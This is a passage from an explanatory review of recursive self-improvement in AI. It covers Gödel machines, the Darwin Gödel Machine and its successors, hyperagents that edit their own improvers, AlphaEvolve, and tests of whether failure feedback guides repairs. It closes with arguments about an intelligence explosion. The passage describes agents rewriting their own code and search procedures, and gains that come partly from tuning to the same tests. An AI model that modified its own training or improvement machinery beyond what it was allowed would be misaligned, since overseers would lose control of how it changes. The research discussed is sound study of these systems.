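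An outside verifier can keep a model's answers accurate even as they become less varied. Running a program in Python can confirm that it works, but it won't produce a different program that the model has stopped writing. A loop could therefore become very accurate within an ever narrower range of answers. Song and colleagues saw signs of this in their loop, where the model checked its own answers. After several rounds, the model was more likely than before to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. They suspect that it rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

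R-Zero is the closest of these systems to a closed loop, and its early decline fits Zenil's conclusion, though unreliable labels could also explain it. J-Zero gets outside information only at the start, through its ready-made judge. It improved for ten rounds, so a nearly closed loop doesn't always degenerate quickly, but this doesn't show what would happen after a hundred rounds.

### When a new skill displaces an old one

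Many skills share the same weights, so training on one can damage another even if every training example is correct. Average scores can hide this forgetting. If one skill improves by ten points and another falls by five, their average still rises by 2.5 points.

Some published results may show forgetting. After Absolute Zero training, one general-purpose model gained 10.9 points in mathematics but solved three fewer of the 164 problems on a programming test, a loss small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system that revises its training data and pipeline. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data that guided the revisions fell from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent. On seven outside tests, the average gain shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when three of the seven scores fell. Either forgetting or overfitting to the data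 that guided the revisions could explain those lower scores.

STaR's habit of starting each round from the original model prevents damage from building up, although Zelikman and colleagues adopted it to avoid overfitting. The disadvantage is that every earlier lesson the system wants to keep must be in the new training set. J-Zero continues from the previous round but subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model:

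$$\text{objective} = \text{reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the reference model}$$

A larger $\beta$ protects old skills more but makes new ones harder to learn. Neither method shows which skills have declined, so the system needs a store of old tasks to repeat after each round, much like the cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules.

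## Can a system rewrite the code that improves it?

SEAL learned to write better training material, but it could not change the procedure that turned this material into new weights. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tried to build systems that can also revise their own improvement procedure.

Douglas Lenat's program AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose mathematical concepts, extend them and judge which were worth pursuing. Its successor, EURISKO, stored each heuristic as an object in the programming language Lisp, which let it write, alter and test heuristics as well as concepts. But it relied on its user to judge the results, a criticism that Ren and colleagues trace to a 1987 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. EURISKO could not reliably identify on its own which changes had led to a later success, so it could keep rewriting its heuristics without improving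 them.

### A machine that waits for proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would judge its rewrites by proving theorems about them. It starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world and earns rewards, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It generates candidate rewrites and proofs about them, and makes a rewrite only after proving that

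$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

where $u$ is the utility.

Both sides of the inequality include all later rewards. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of the problem solver but delete the proof searcher to free up memory. The left side includes the extra reward from the higher speed. The right side includes the reward from any better rewrite the machine would find if it waited. If waiting is worth more, no valid proof exists and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, so the machine doesn't need a separate program to improve the searcher.

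Some proofs would be easy. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either one. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher would clearly save more time than the change takes to install. A proof is also possible when the outcome is uncertain, because the utility is an expected value and the axioms include probability theory.

Most changes that engineers care about are much harder to prove useful. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether a coding agent benefits from a tool that runs tests depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a tool tuned for one setting may confuse the agent in another. To prove an expected gain, the machine would need axioms about how a large neural network behaves on software it has never seen, and nobody knows how to write them. A false axiom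 would be worse than a missing one, because the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass up some good rewrites because it couldn't prove them useful. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs it couldn't find in time. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when a rewrite can't be proved useful. Yet engineers regularly adopt improvements they have tested but never proved.

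### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does the same. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most experiments) and a short Python program around it. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The DGM keeps this agent and its working descendants in an archive, and nearly all of them can still become the parent of a new agent.

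It chooses parents at random, but not with equal probability. Each agent's weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $s$ is its score on the tests and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent, whose possibilities it hasn't explored.

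A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, and the results of the hidden tests that graded the task. Its instructions are to propose one change that would improve the agent's coding in general, and to write it as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing a child. One such change let the editing tool show selected lines and replace specific text, so the agent no longer had to overwrite whole files. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

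The child is then tested in stages. The first ten tasks check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, an agent that scores above 40 per cent and ranks among the top two continues until it has attempted 200 tasks in total. Testing in stages saves money, because running one agent on 60 of these tasks costs about \$350.

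A child agent must run and still be able to edit code to enter the archive, but it doesn't have to beat its parent. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The agents used o3-mini in the Polyglot tests. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed.

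| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the gain, because one bad edit then handicapped every later agent. In another version, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements in later agents did not improve the editing. The full DGM beat this version by 11 and 10 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for continued progress.

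However, that comparison doesn't isolate the editor's effect. A full run on SWE-bench cost about \$22,000, while a run with a fixed editor cost about \$10,000. In the full run, 51 per cent of edits produced an agent that could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent with the fixed editor. The editor may have become more reliable, but the full DGM also had more working agents to choose from. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) re-analysed the logs and found no sign that better agents made better edits.

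The scores also somewhat overstate the final agents' ability, because the same tasks had guided the search. On the full Polyglot set, which includes many tasks the search never used, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent instead of 38.0. A stricter test is to run each agent on the benchmark it wasn't developed on. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2, so some of its improvement applied to coding in general. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 at the start.

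Transfer to other models was just as uneven. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent code developed on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the code developed on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The Polyglot changes may have compensated mainly for weaknesses of o3-mini.

The researchers kept the models' weights, o1's instructions, the rules for choosing parents and the tests unchanged. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this for future work because training is expensive. They also assume that an agent that does better on coding tests is better at editing itself. This is plausible because both are coding tasks, but later work casts doubt on it.

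### Choosing agents by their descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the measure each such system used to rank agents with the best score later reached by an agent's descendants. For the DGM's measure, the correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agents that coded well often had descendants that did poorly. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because a score based on a few tasks is unreliable, so the low correlations don't prove that coding and self-editing are separate skills.

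Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), ranks possible parents by the results of the whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed by the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes six tests out of ten, but its two children pass three each. Agent B passes only four, but its children pass six and seven. The DGM would favour A, which has the higher score and the same number of children. The HGM would favour B, because B and its children have passed 17 of 30 tests, compared with 12 of 30 for A and its children. The HGM's choice is partly random, so an agent with few results can still be picked. The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a child that keeps failing.

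The clade score correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results were given more weight. When all agents were weighted equally, its lead over the DGM's measure on SWE-bench was much smaller, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.41 respectively.

The HGM and the DGM started from the same agent, which scored 40.0 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had a limit of 800 test attempts. The HGM raised the score to 56.7 per cent and the DGM raised it to 53.3, a difference of only two tasks. The HGM's saving in computing time is more impressive. It used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the DGM, although part of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

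In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, though these tasks also guided the search. On related tasks that the system had never used, the starting agent scored 34.8 per cent and the final agent 40.1. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by human engineers, scored 39.6 with the same model, so the HGM's final agent roughly matched it.

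The agents could edit their prompts, tools and control logic, but not the weights, tests, budget or search procedure. Any gain the HGM made over the DGM came from a better search procedure, which people had written.

### Making the procedure itself editable

In the DGM, people also wrote the instructions o1 follows to turn a failure into a proposed change. This is a serious restriction outside programming, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't get better at editing its own code as a result.

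*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and several universities, describes a program called a hyperagent, which combines the agent that does the task with the agent that makes the changes and can edit all of itself. The part that makes changes starts out very simple. It receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and it may change any of the code. The weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

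On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full set. The advantage appeared in two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The system practised on rewards for walking forward and was then tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tests.

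| Version | Paper decisions (% correct) | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0 | 0.213 |
| DGM with its coding instructions | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by people | 59 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on the paper task because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the jump to 71 per cent came from learning how to submit an answer. The difference between hyperagents and the adapted DGM could be due to chance, but hyperagents did at least as well without anyone rewriting the instructions for each new task.

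In several logged runs, the editor added to itself a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one memory entry from the paper task, it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and it proposed combining the two. After a later change made the agent accept 94 per cent of papers, the editor recorded this as an over-correction and set stricter acceptance criteria in its next edit.

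### Testing the editor separately

These additions look useful, but they could also be clutter that happened to survive in successful agents. To find out, Zhang and colleagues froze the editor and measured how much it could improve an agent on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Their measure is

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score of the best new agent} - \text{score of the starting agent}$$

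where the editor may produce up to $k$ new agents and a separate set of validation tasks decides which is best. They used $k = 50$. They also transferred the two halves of the earlier hyperagents separately, which shows where the benefit came from.

| Brought from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task-solving part only | 10 |
| Editor only | 62 |
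| Both | 63 |

This is close to the swap test that Chen and colleagues recommend, because the first and third rows have the same starting agent and number of rounds and differ only in the editor. The practised editor did far better. In a similar test with the editor frozen, the DGM's agents from the paper and robot tasks produced no gain on mathematics grading, even though they came from the version that people had adapted.

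The gain was large partly because the original editor was poor. The starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, and in the typical run the original editor didn't fix this in 50 rounds, though a competent programmer would presumably have fixed it in one.

The advantage also shrank when the original editor could improve too. Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds with self-editing switched on. Those that started with the earlier experience reached 64 per cent and those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience gave a head start but did not clearly lead to a higher final level. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

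### Speeding up the training of the next model

None of the agents so far changed the model they ran on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that affected its own model indirectly, by improving the software and hardware used to train it.

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions can be scored by a program. It keeps a database of candidate programs and puts some of them into a prompt. Two versions of Google's Gemini model then propose changes. Gemini Flash, which is faster, provides a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro provides better ones. Automatic evaluators run and score the new programs, and the scores help determine which ones go into later prompts.

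One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small routine that runs repeatedly on the chips that train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about that much.

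AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. It reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. That may matter more than the 1 per cent, because engineers can try many more ideas.

These gains feed back to AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, but the effect is weak and slow. Faster training saves money or allows a slightly larger training run, and AlphaEvolve benefits only after Google has trained a new model and connected it. If every new model led to another 1 per cent saving, ten of them would cut the training time by just under 10 per cent, so progress would be steady but would not accelerate. AlphaEvolve also did not change its own search procedure in these cases. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible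 That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, similarly reported in July that AI could optimise small parts of its own software but that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself.

### An editable improver and a better one

A system that can rewrite its improver may still have an improver that never gets better. Suppose half of an improver's edits raise an agent's score by three points and the other half lower it by three, so the average change is zero. If the tests are accurate and the system keeps only the edits that raise the score, the score still rises by an average of 1.5 points per attempted edit. The agents could therefore keep improving even if the improver rewrote itself after every round without getting any better at making edits.

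An improver can also get better without editing itself. People made the HGM's search more efficient by redesigning the part that its agents couldn't edit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes a system called Dream-RSI, which replays its past discoveries to revise its strategy for exploring ideas, but leaves the coding agent unchanged. A list of a system's editable parts doesn't show which of them, if any, caused its improvement.

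On the five-level scale of Duan and colleagues, hyperagents meet the structural condition for the top level, because later generations inherit and reuse changes to the improvement procedure. In the frozen-editor test, they also come close to meeting the effective condition, at least for one new task and from a very low starting point. But the test compares only two editors, an original and a practised one. Showing that the improvements compound would require repeated swap tests on editors from many successive stages.

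## Do the gains come from the errors?

Most of the systems described so far show a model one of its failures and prompt it to make a change. If the score then rises, the model may have learned from the failure. It may instead have made changes more or less at random, while the system kept the ones that happened to help. Or the change might have been useful regardless of which failure the model was shown. The difference affects how far such a system can improve, because a model that learns from its errors should need fewer attempts for each improvement than one that makes random changes.

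### A fair test of whether a failure guides its repair

In October 2026, Rong He published a way to tell these explanations apart. The method tests whether a revision repairs the failure that prompted it more often than it repairs the system's other failures.

Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks. The system picks one of them at random as the target, a model reads the record of that failure and revises the agent, and the revised agent passes 3 of the 20. If the record had no influence on the revision, the target is as likely as any other task to be among the three, so its chance is 3 in 20. If the revision was aimed at the target, the chance should be higher. For each revision, the measure, called directedness, is

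$$d = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if the revision repaired the target} \\ -s & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of the other failures that the revision repaired. In the example, $d$ is $1 - 2/19$, or 0.89, if the target is among the three, and $-3/19$, or −0.16, if it isn't. The first outcome happens 15 per cent of the time by chance, so the average is exactly zero when the failure has no influence.

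This works only if the target is chosen at random. If an engineer picked the failures that looked easiest to fix, the revised agents would pass those tasks more often even if the model never read the records. Random choice gives easy and hard tasks the same chance of being the target, so nobody has to estimate how hard each task is. The idea follows a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

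When the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the coding agent that edits its own code, works from a failed task, it picks the task at random. Its public logs record how every new agent did on each task it attempted, so repairs of the target task can be compared with repairs of other failures. In the 145 revisions that He could check, the new agent passed the target task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The new agents repaired 8.3 per cent of targets and 11.6 per cent of other failures, a difference small enough to be luck. The test would almost certainly have detected a 10-point advantage for targets, which would roughly double the repair rate, but it could have missed an advantage of a few points. The revisions didn't favour failures in the target's programming language or software project either.

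The DGM's design may explain this. The model that reads the failure has instructions to propose a general improvement, and the agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failure. Early in one run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A change like that can be very useful and still have a directedness of zero, because it helps with all failures equally. The null result therefore shows only that reading about a particular failure gave no detectable advantage in repairing it. The feedback may still have been useful and the diagnoses correct.

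### What selection can do with undirected edits

The DGM's edits helped little on average. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 tasks that parent and child had both attempted, and the average gain was 1.1 percentage points. Across the SWE-bench runs, edits based on the model's own diagnosis raised the score by 0.33 points, almost the same as the 0.34 points from edits aimed at goals the designers had written, such as "solve empty patches".

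But the effects of the edits varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after allowing for noise in the tests. If the effects of ten edits to the same agent follow a bell curve with this spread and an average of zero, selecting the best edit improves the agent by about 10 points on average. Three rounds of such selection would raise an agent's score from 20 to about 50 per cent.

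This calculation leaves out broken agents, misleading test scores and the shrinking room for improvement. A simulation by He included all three, along with the DGM's rules for choosing parents. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero. The table compares the best SWE-bench scores in 2,000 simulations of each version with those of the real runs.

| Version of the DGM | Simulated best score, median (%) | Range of the middle 90% of simulations | Real best score (%) |
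|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51 | 37–65 | 50 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 44 | 31–59 | 39 |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 24 | 23–27 | 23 |

Undirected edits and a good filter would therefore have been enough to produce the DGM's rise, but the simulation doesn't prove that they did. It took the spread of its edits from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, and its range of results is wide enough to fit other explanations. The DGM version without an archive gives a firmer limit on how much the average edit helped, because it keeps every working agent, good or bad. It barely improved in 80 rounds, which would be unlikely if the average edit in that run had added more than about half a point.

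### When the model sees the right answer

The DGM's logs can't show whether feedback could guide a repair under better conditions, so He also ran controlled experiments. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions. The same model then received one randomly chosen question it had gotten wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

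Some runs began with three lines of sound instructions. Others began with the same lines plus three wrong rules, including rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten and writing counts in words.

| | Sound instructions | Instructions with planted wrong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score (%) | 79.4 | 53.3 |
| Target repaired (% of revisions) | 52 | 61 |
| Other failures repaired (%) | 27 | 24 |
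| Correct answers broken (%) | 31 | 11 |
| Average change in score (points) | −19.0 | +5.4 |

Here the feedback clearly did direct the repairs, and yet revising the sound instructions made the model much worse. If a revision repairs a share $r$ of the $F$ failures and breaks a share $b$ of the correct answers, then on $N$ questions

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{rF - b(N - F)}{N}$$

With sound instructions, the average revision fixed about 10 of 37 failures but broke about 44 of 143 correct answers. To avoid a net loss, it could have broken only about 7 per cent of the correct answers. The planted rules had caused more failures and left fewer correct answers to break, so the limit in that case was about 22 per cent. The same problem arises when a model reviews its own answers.

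Much of the damage came from problems with length and format rather than reasoning. The sound instructions told the model to keep its reasoning under 150 words and finish with a line beginning "Answer:". In 58 per cent of the broken cases, the model ran out of space before answering, used another format or left out the answer line. Revisions that kept the original wording on length and format lowered the score by 4.9 points, compared with 26.0 points for those that rewrote it. With more space and more lenient grading, the average loss shrank to 9.8 points, so the revisions still did more harm than good.

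The model could also focus on the right rule but misunderstand it. In 12 cases, it had written a number as a word, such as "five", because a planted rule required it, but the answer key had "5". None of the 12 revisions fixed this. In six, the model wrongly attributed the error to not following the rule, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The model did better with the rounding rule, successfully restricting it in five of six cases.

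### Why one repair sometimes helps with new questions

A second study tested whether repairs carry over to 240 held-out questions. Its hypotheses were fixed in advance, it included a second small model, Phi-4-mini, and the models couldn't edit the wording on length and format. For each target failure, the model saw either that failure or another in the same category. Seeing the target itself made Qwen3-4B's revisions 20 percentage points more likely to repair it, with a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 32. For Phi-4-mini the increase was 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

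Qwen3-4B now got wrong only 5 to 7 per cent of the held-out questions it had previously answered correctly, but repairing a target still rarely helped with new questions. When the model started with sound instructions, held-out accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the feedback and how much it could edit. When it started with a planted rounding rule, accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Removing that rule corrects the answers to many arithmetic questions, whereas spotting the trap in one puzzle may not help with any other question.

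In another experiment, an agent wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's orders and prices, using a library of helper functions. No bugs were planted, but the agent still made systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents. Revisions limited to the relevant helper or piece of guidance raised its accuracy on held-out questions by 9.8 points. Another failure of the same kind was as useful to the model here as the target failure, because both had the same cause. A test that compares a target only with similar failures can therefore show no effect in the very cases where feedback is most useful.

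But the experimenter had told the model where to make these changes. Averaged over agents with and without planted bugs, edits to the right part raised held-out accuracy by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 when the model could rewrite everything. Telling the model where to edit also helped more than showing it a relevant mistake. When Qwen3-4B could edit only its arithmetic instructions, it corrected 65 per cent of the held-out errors caused by the rounding rule, even after seeing a failure from an unrelated category. With the same feedback but freedom to rewrite all the instructions, it corrected 8 per cent.

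These results are for single revisions, and a loop might accumulate benefits too small to show in one. So He ran loops of eight steps. Each step drew a new failure and kept the revision unless accuracy on separate selection questions fell. The comparison was GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that keeps a pool of candidates, with a similar testing budget. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

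| Method | From sound instructions | From instructions with the rounding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, rewriting everything | +0.4 | +14.5 |
| Eight steps, rewriting one part at a time | +0.6 | +13.3 |
| GEPA | −0.3 | +14.4 |

All three methods succeeded by removing the rounding rule, and none found much else to improve. Each loop had eight runs and GEPA had four from each starting point, which is too few to rule out a difference of a few points between the methods.

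The results suggest that learning from errors helps when many errors share a cause that the system can change. They don't establish this, because the instructions with planted rules also started from a lower score and had more room to improve. The results also come from one author and, apart from the DGM's logs, from models with about 4 billion weights. Such models probably diagnose mistakes much less well than the best current models. A stronger model might find shared causes that these models missed in the sound instructions.

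### Improving with the wrong answers

If the gain comes from the content of the errors, false information about them should do harm. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its own prompt after seeing questions, its attempts and the answer key. In some runs they falsified the key, for example by marking the option after the correct one as right on multiple-choice science questions.

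The false answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of three sets of questions. The main comparisons used 30 runs of each kind and had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large drop, so a small one could have gone undetected. The model also did not learn to give the false answers, even after ten passes through the same 30 questions. Leaving the answers out reduced accuracy on one set, made up of logic puzzles about who is lying.

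Melcer and colleagues think the revisions mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely use anything specific to one question. Consistent with this, asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised accuracy on two of the three sets. Revisions based on real attempts did better than those made without questions on the logic puzzles and on an arithmetic set, so the model did learn something from seeing its work. It can still see the questions and its attempts when the answer key is false.

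One of the best prompts worked because of a mistake. The model answered "unknown" to the logic puzzles far too often, though that answer is occasionally right. A second model, acting as a critic, wrongly classified a puzzle whose answer was "unknown" as having a definite solution. The revised prompt then included an emphatic instruction that these puzzles always have definite answers. This is false, but it raised accuracy because it stopped the model from defaulting to "unknown". Revisions based on the true answers usually produced more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", but the model often followed only part of it. A stored lesson can therefore raise a score without being true, and an expert checking this rule for accuracy would have rejected it.

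### Testing the improver itself

None of these experiments tests whether an improver gets better with practice. That requires a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same system with the same budget. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports such a test. In its loop, an open Qwen model with 35 billion weights revises its own training data, harness and weights. After each round, another part of the program rewrites the instructions for how the improver diagnoses failures and spends its budget. The table shows the average gain on four sets of held-out tasks, in percentage points.

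| | Working on the starting system | Working on the system after round one |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | +10.9 | +4.9 |
| Updated improver | not tested | +7.2 |

The update made the improver better, even though the gains shrank between rounds. In the run itself, the original improver gained 10.9 points in the first round and the updated one gained 7.2 in the second. The second round was harder because the easiest improvements had already been made. When the original improver worked on the same second-round system with the same budget, it gained only 4.9 points. Comparing gains across rounds can also make an improver that never changes seem to get better, if it reaches a system that is easier to improve.

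The second column is the swap test. Chen and colleagues prove that if a system's state fully determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs can replace this test, because in those runs each improver works only on its own system. They also require both improvers to start from identical copies, because two systems with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve.

Few researchers run the test. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 114 studies, including the 90 already mentioned, which call their own systems recursively self-improving. By the survey's count, 60 per cent of those 90 used held-out tasks and 22 per cent audited repeated runs. These figures are probably too high, because the survey relied mainly on AI-assisted reading of the papers. People checked a random sample that included 22 of the 90, and among those 22 the shares were 45 and 14 per cent.

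Twenty-six of the studies claim a better improver, and 23 of those report some comparison that bears on the claim. Only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Another seven, including the DGM paper, compared a whole run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps overall, but the two runs soon work on different systems, and the advantage can have a mundane cause. For example, the DGM's self-editing run on SWE-bench had more working agents to choose from. The share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43 to 55 per cent between the first and second halves of that run, but fell from 42 to 23 per cent in the run where the starting agent made every edit.

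*MetaRSI / RSI2* is one of the four swap tests, and the other three also give some support to the claim of a better improver. *Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws overview figures for scientific papers. It has one set of instructions for drawing and another for turning people's criticism into better drawing instructions. Yuan and colleagues tested the original and revised versions of the second set on the same drawing instructions and the same criticism. The resulting figures showed 81.6 per cent of the required relationships correctly with the original version and 91.5 per cent with the revised one. The revised version did better on 34 of 48 test papers and worse on 5. However, it may have been helped by having developed in the same learning history that supplied the criticism, and only one such history was tested. The system also did not improve its improver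 alone, because people decided which revisions to keep.

The results of the third test depended on the model. STOP, a 2023 program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other programs, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a weaker open model. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports the fourth test, in which a model trained for one round designed better workflows for the same tasks than the original did. The paper's wider results are less convincing. As Chen and colleagues point out, the system's gains came from scores given by other models, one of which had also written the practice tasks, and the system showed no clear gain on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

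A study that did not claim to have produced a better improver ran the same kind of test and found almost no difference. Its system, AIDE², had discovered a new research agent. This agent and one designed by people each tried to improve the same starting system, and after three runs each, their average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. Researchers who get such a result are less likely to claim a better improver, so counting only studies that make the claim will tend to miss the failures.

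Even a successful swap test shows only that one improver is better than another, but *MetaRSI / RSI2* also reports gains over five rounds. Updating the improver raised the total gain from 20.7 to 26.2 points, but progress slowed with or without the updates. The gain per round fell from 7.2 points in round two to 1.4 in round five with updates, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. The average score was still only about 66 per cent, so the tests as a whole left room for further improvement.

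## Why might self-improvement lead to superintelligence, or stop short of it?

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the gains shrank from round to round even though the improver was getting better. The case for superintelligence depends on each improvement leading to another at least as large. I. J. Good made this case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

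The argument starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human, so it covers how a superintelligence might improve further, but not how a less capable machine could become one.

### The argument in three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap by starting lower:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
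3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Each step allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, which would stop people or machines from using their abilities. He thought that if the process failed, the most likely cause would be a lack of motivation to continue or active prevention.

He argues that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because they can plan ahead, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. It is hard to say whether it has arrived, because AI now solves problems that defeated specialists but still fails at some easy ones. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale. An AI can make an obvious mistake and still be outstandingly capable, and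 a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do anything else.

Chalmers anticipated this difficulty and showed that the argument works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, grows along with the ability to create systems that have it. Whether other abilities would grow too is a separate question.

### Is there room above human intelligence?

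The second premise fails if intelligence has a ceiling and people are already close to it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where more intelligence is no help once a player has a perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy in principle, though no computer could search far enough to find it. The paper measures general intelligence as an agent's average performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simple ones. Every agent scores between 0 and 1, so the score cannot grow without limit.

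This rules out infinite intelligence, which the laws of physics probably rule out anyway. It rules out superintelligence only if human intelligence is already near the limit. Hutter doubts that it is but can't rule it out, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit.

The premise could also fail because of how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers points out that some methods cannot be extended. For example, a more accurate copy of a human brain would be no cleverer than the brain. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution can usually be improved after they first succeed. Even a system that learns only by imitating experts could surpass them.

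### Does a better designer build a proportionally better machine?

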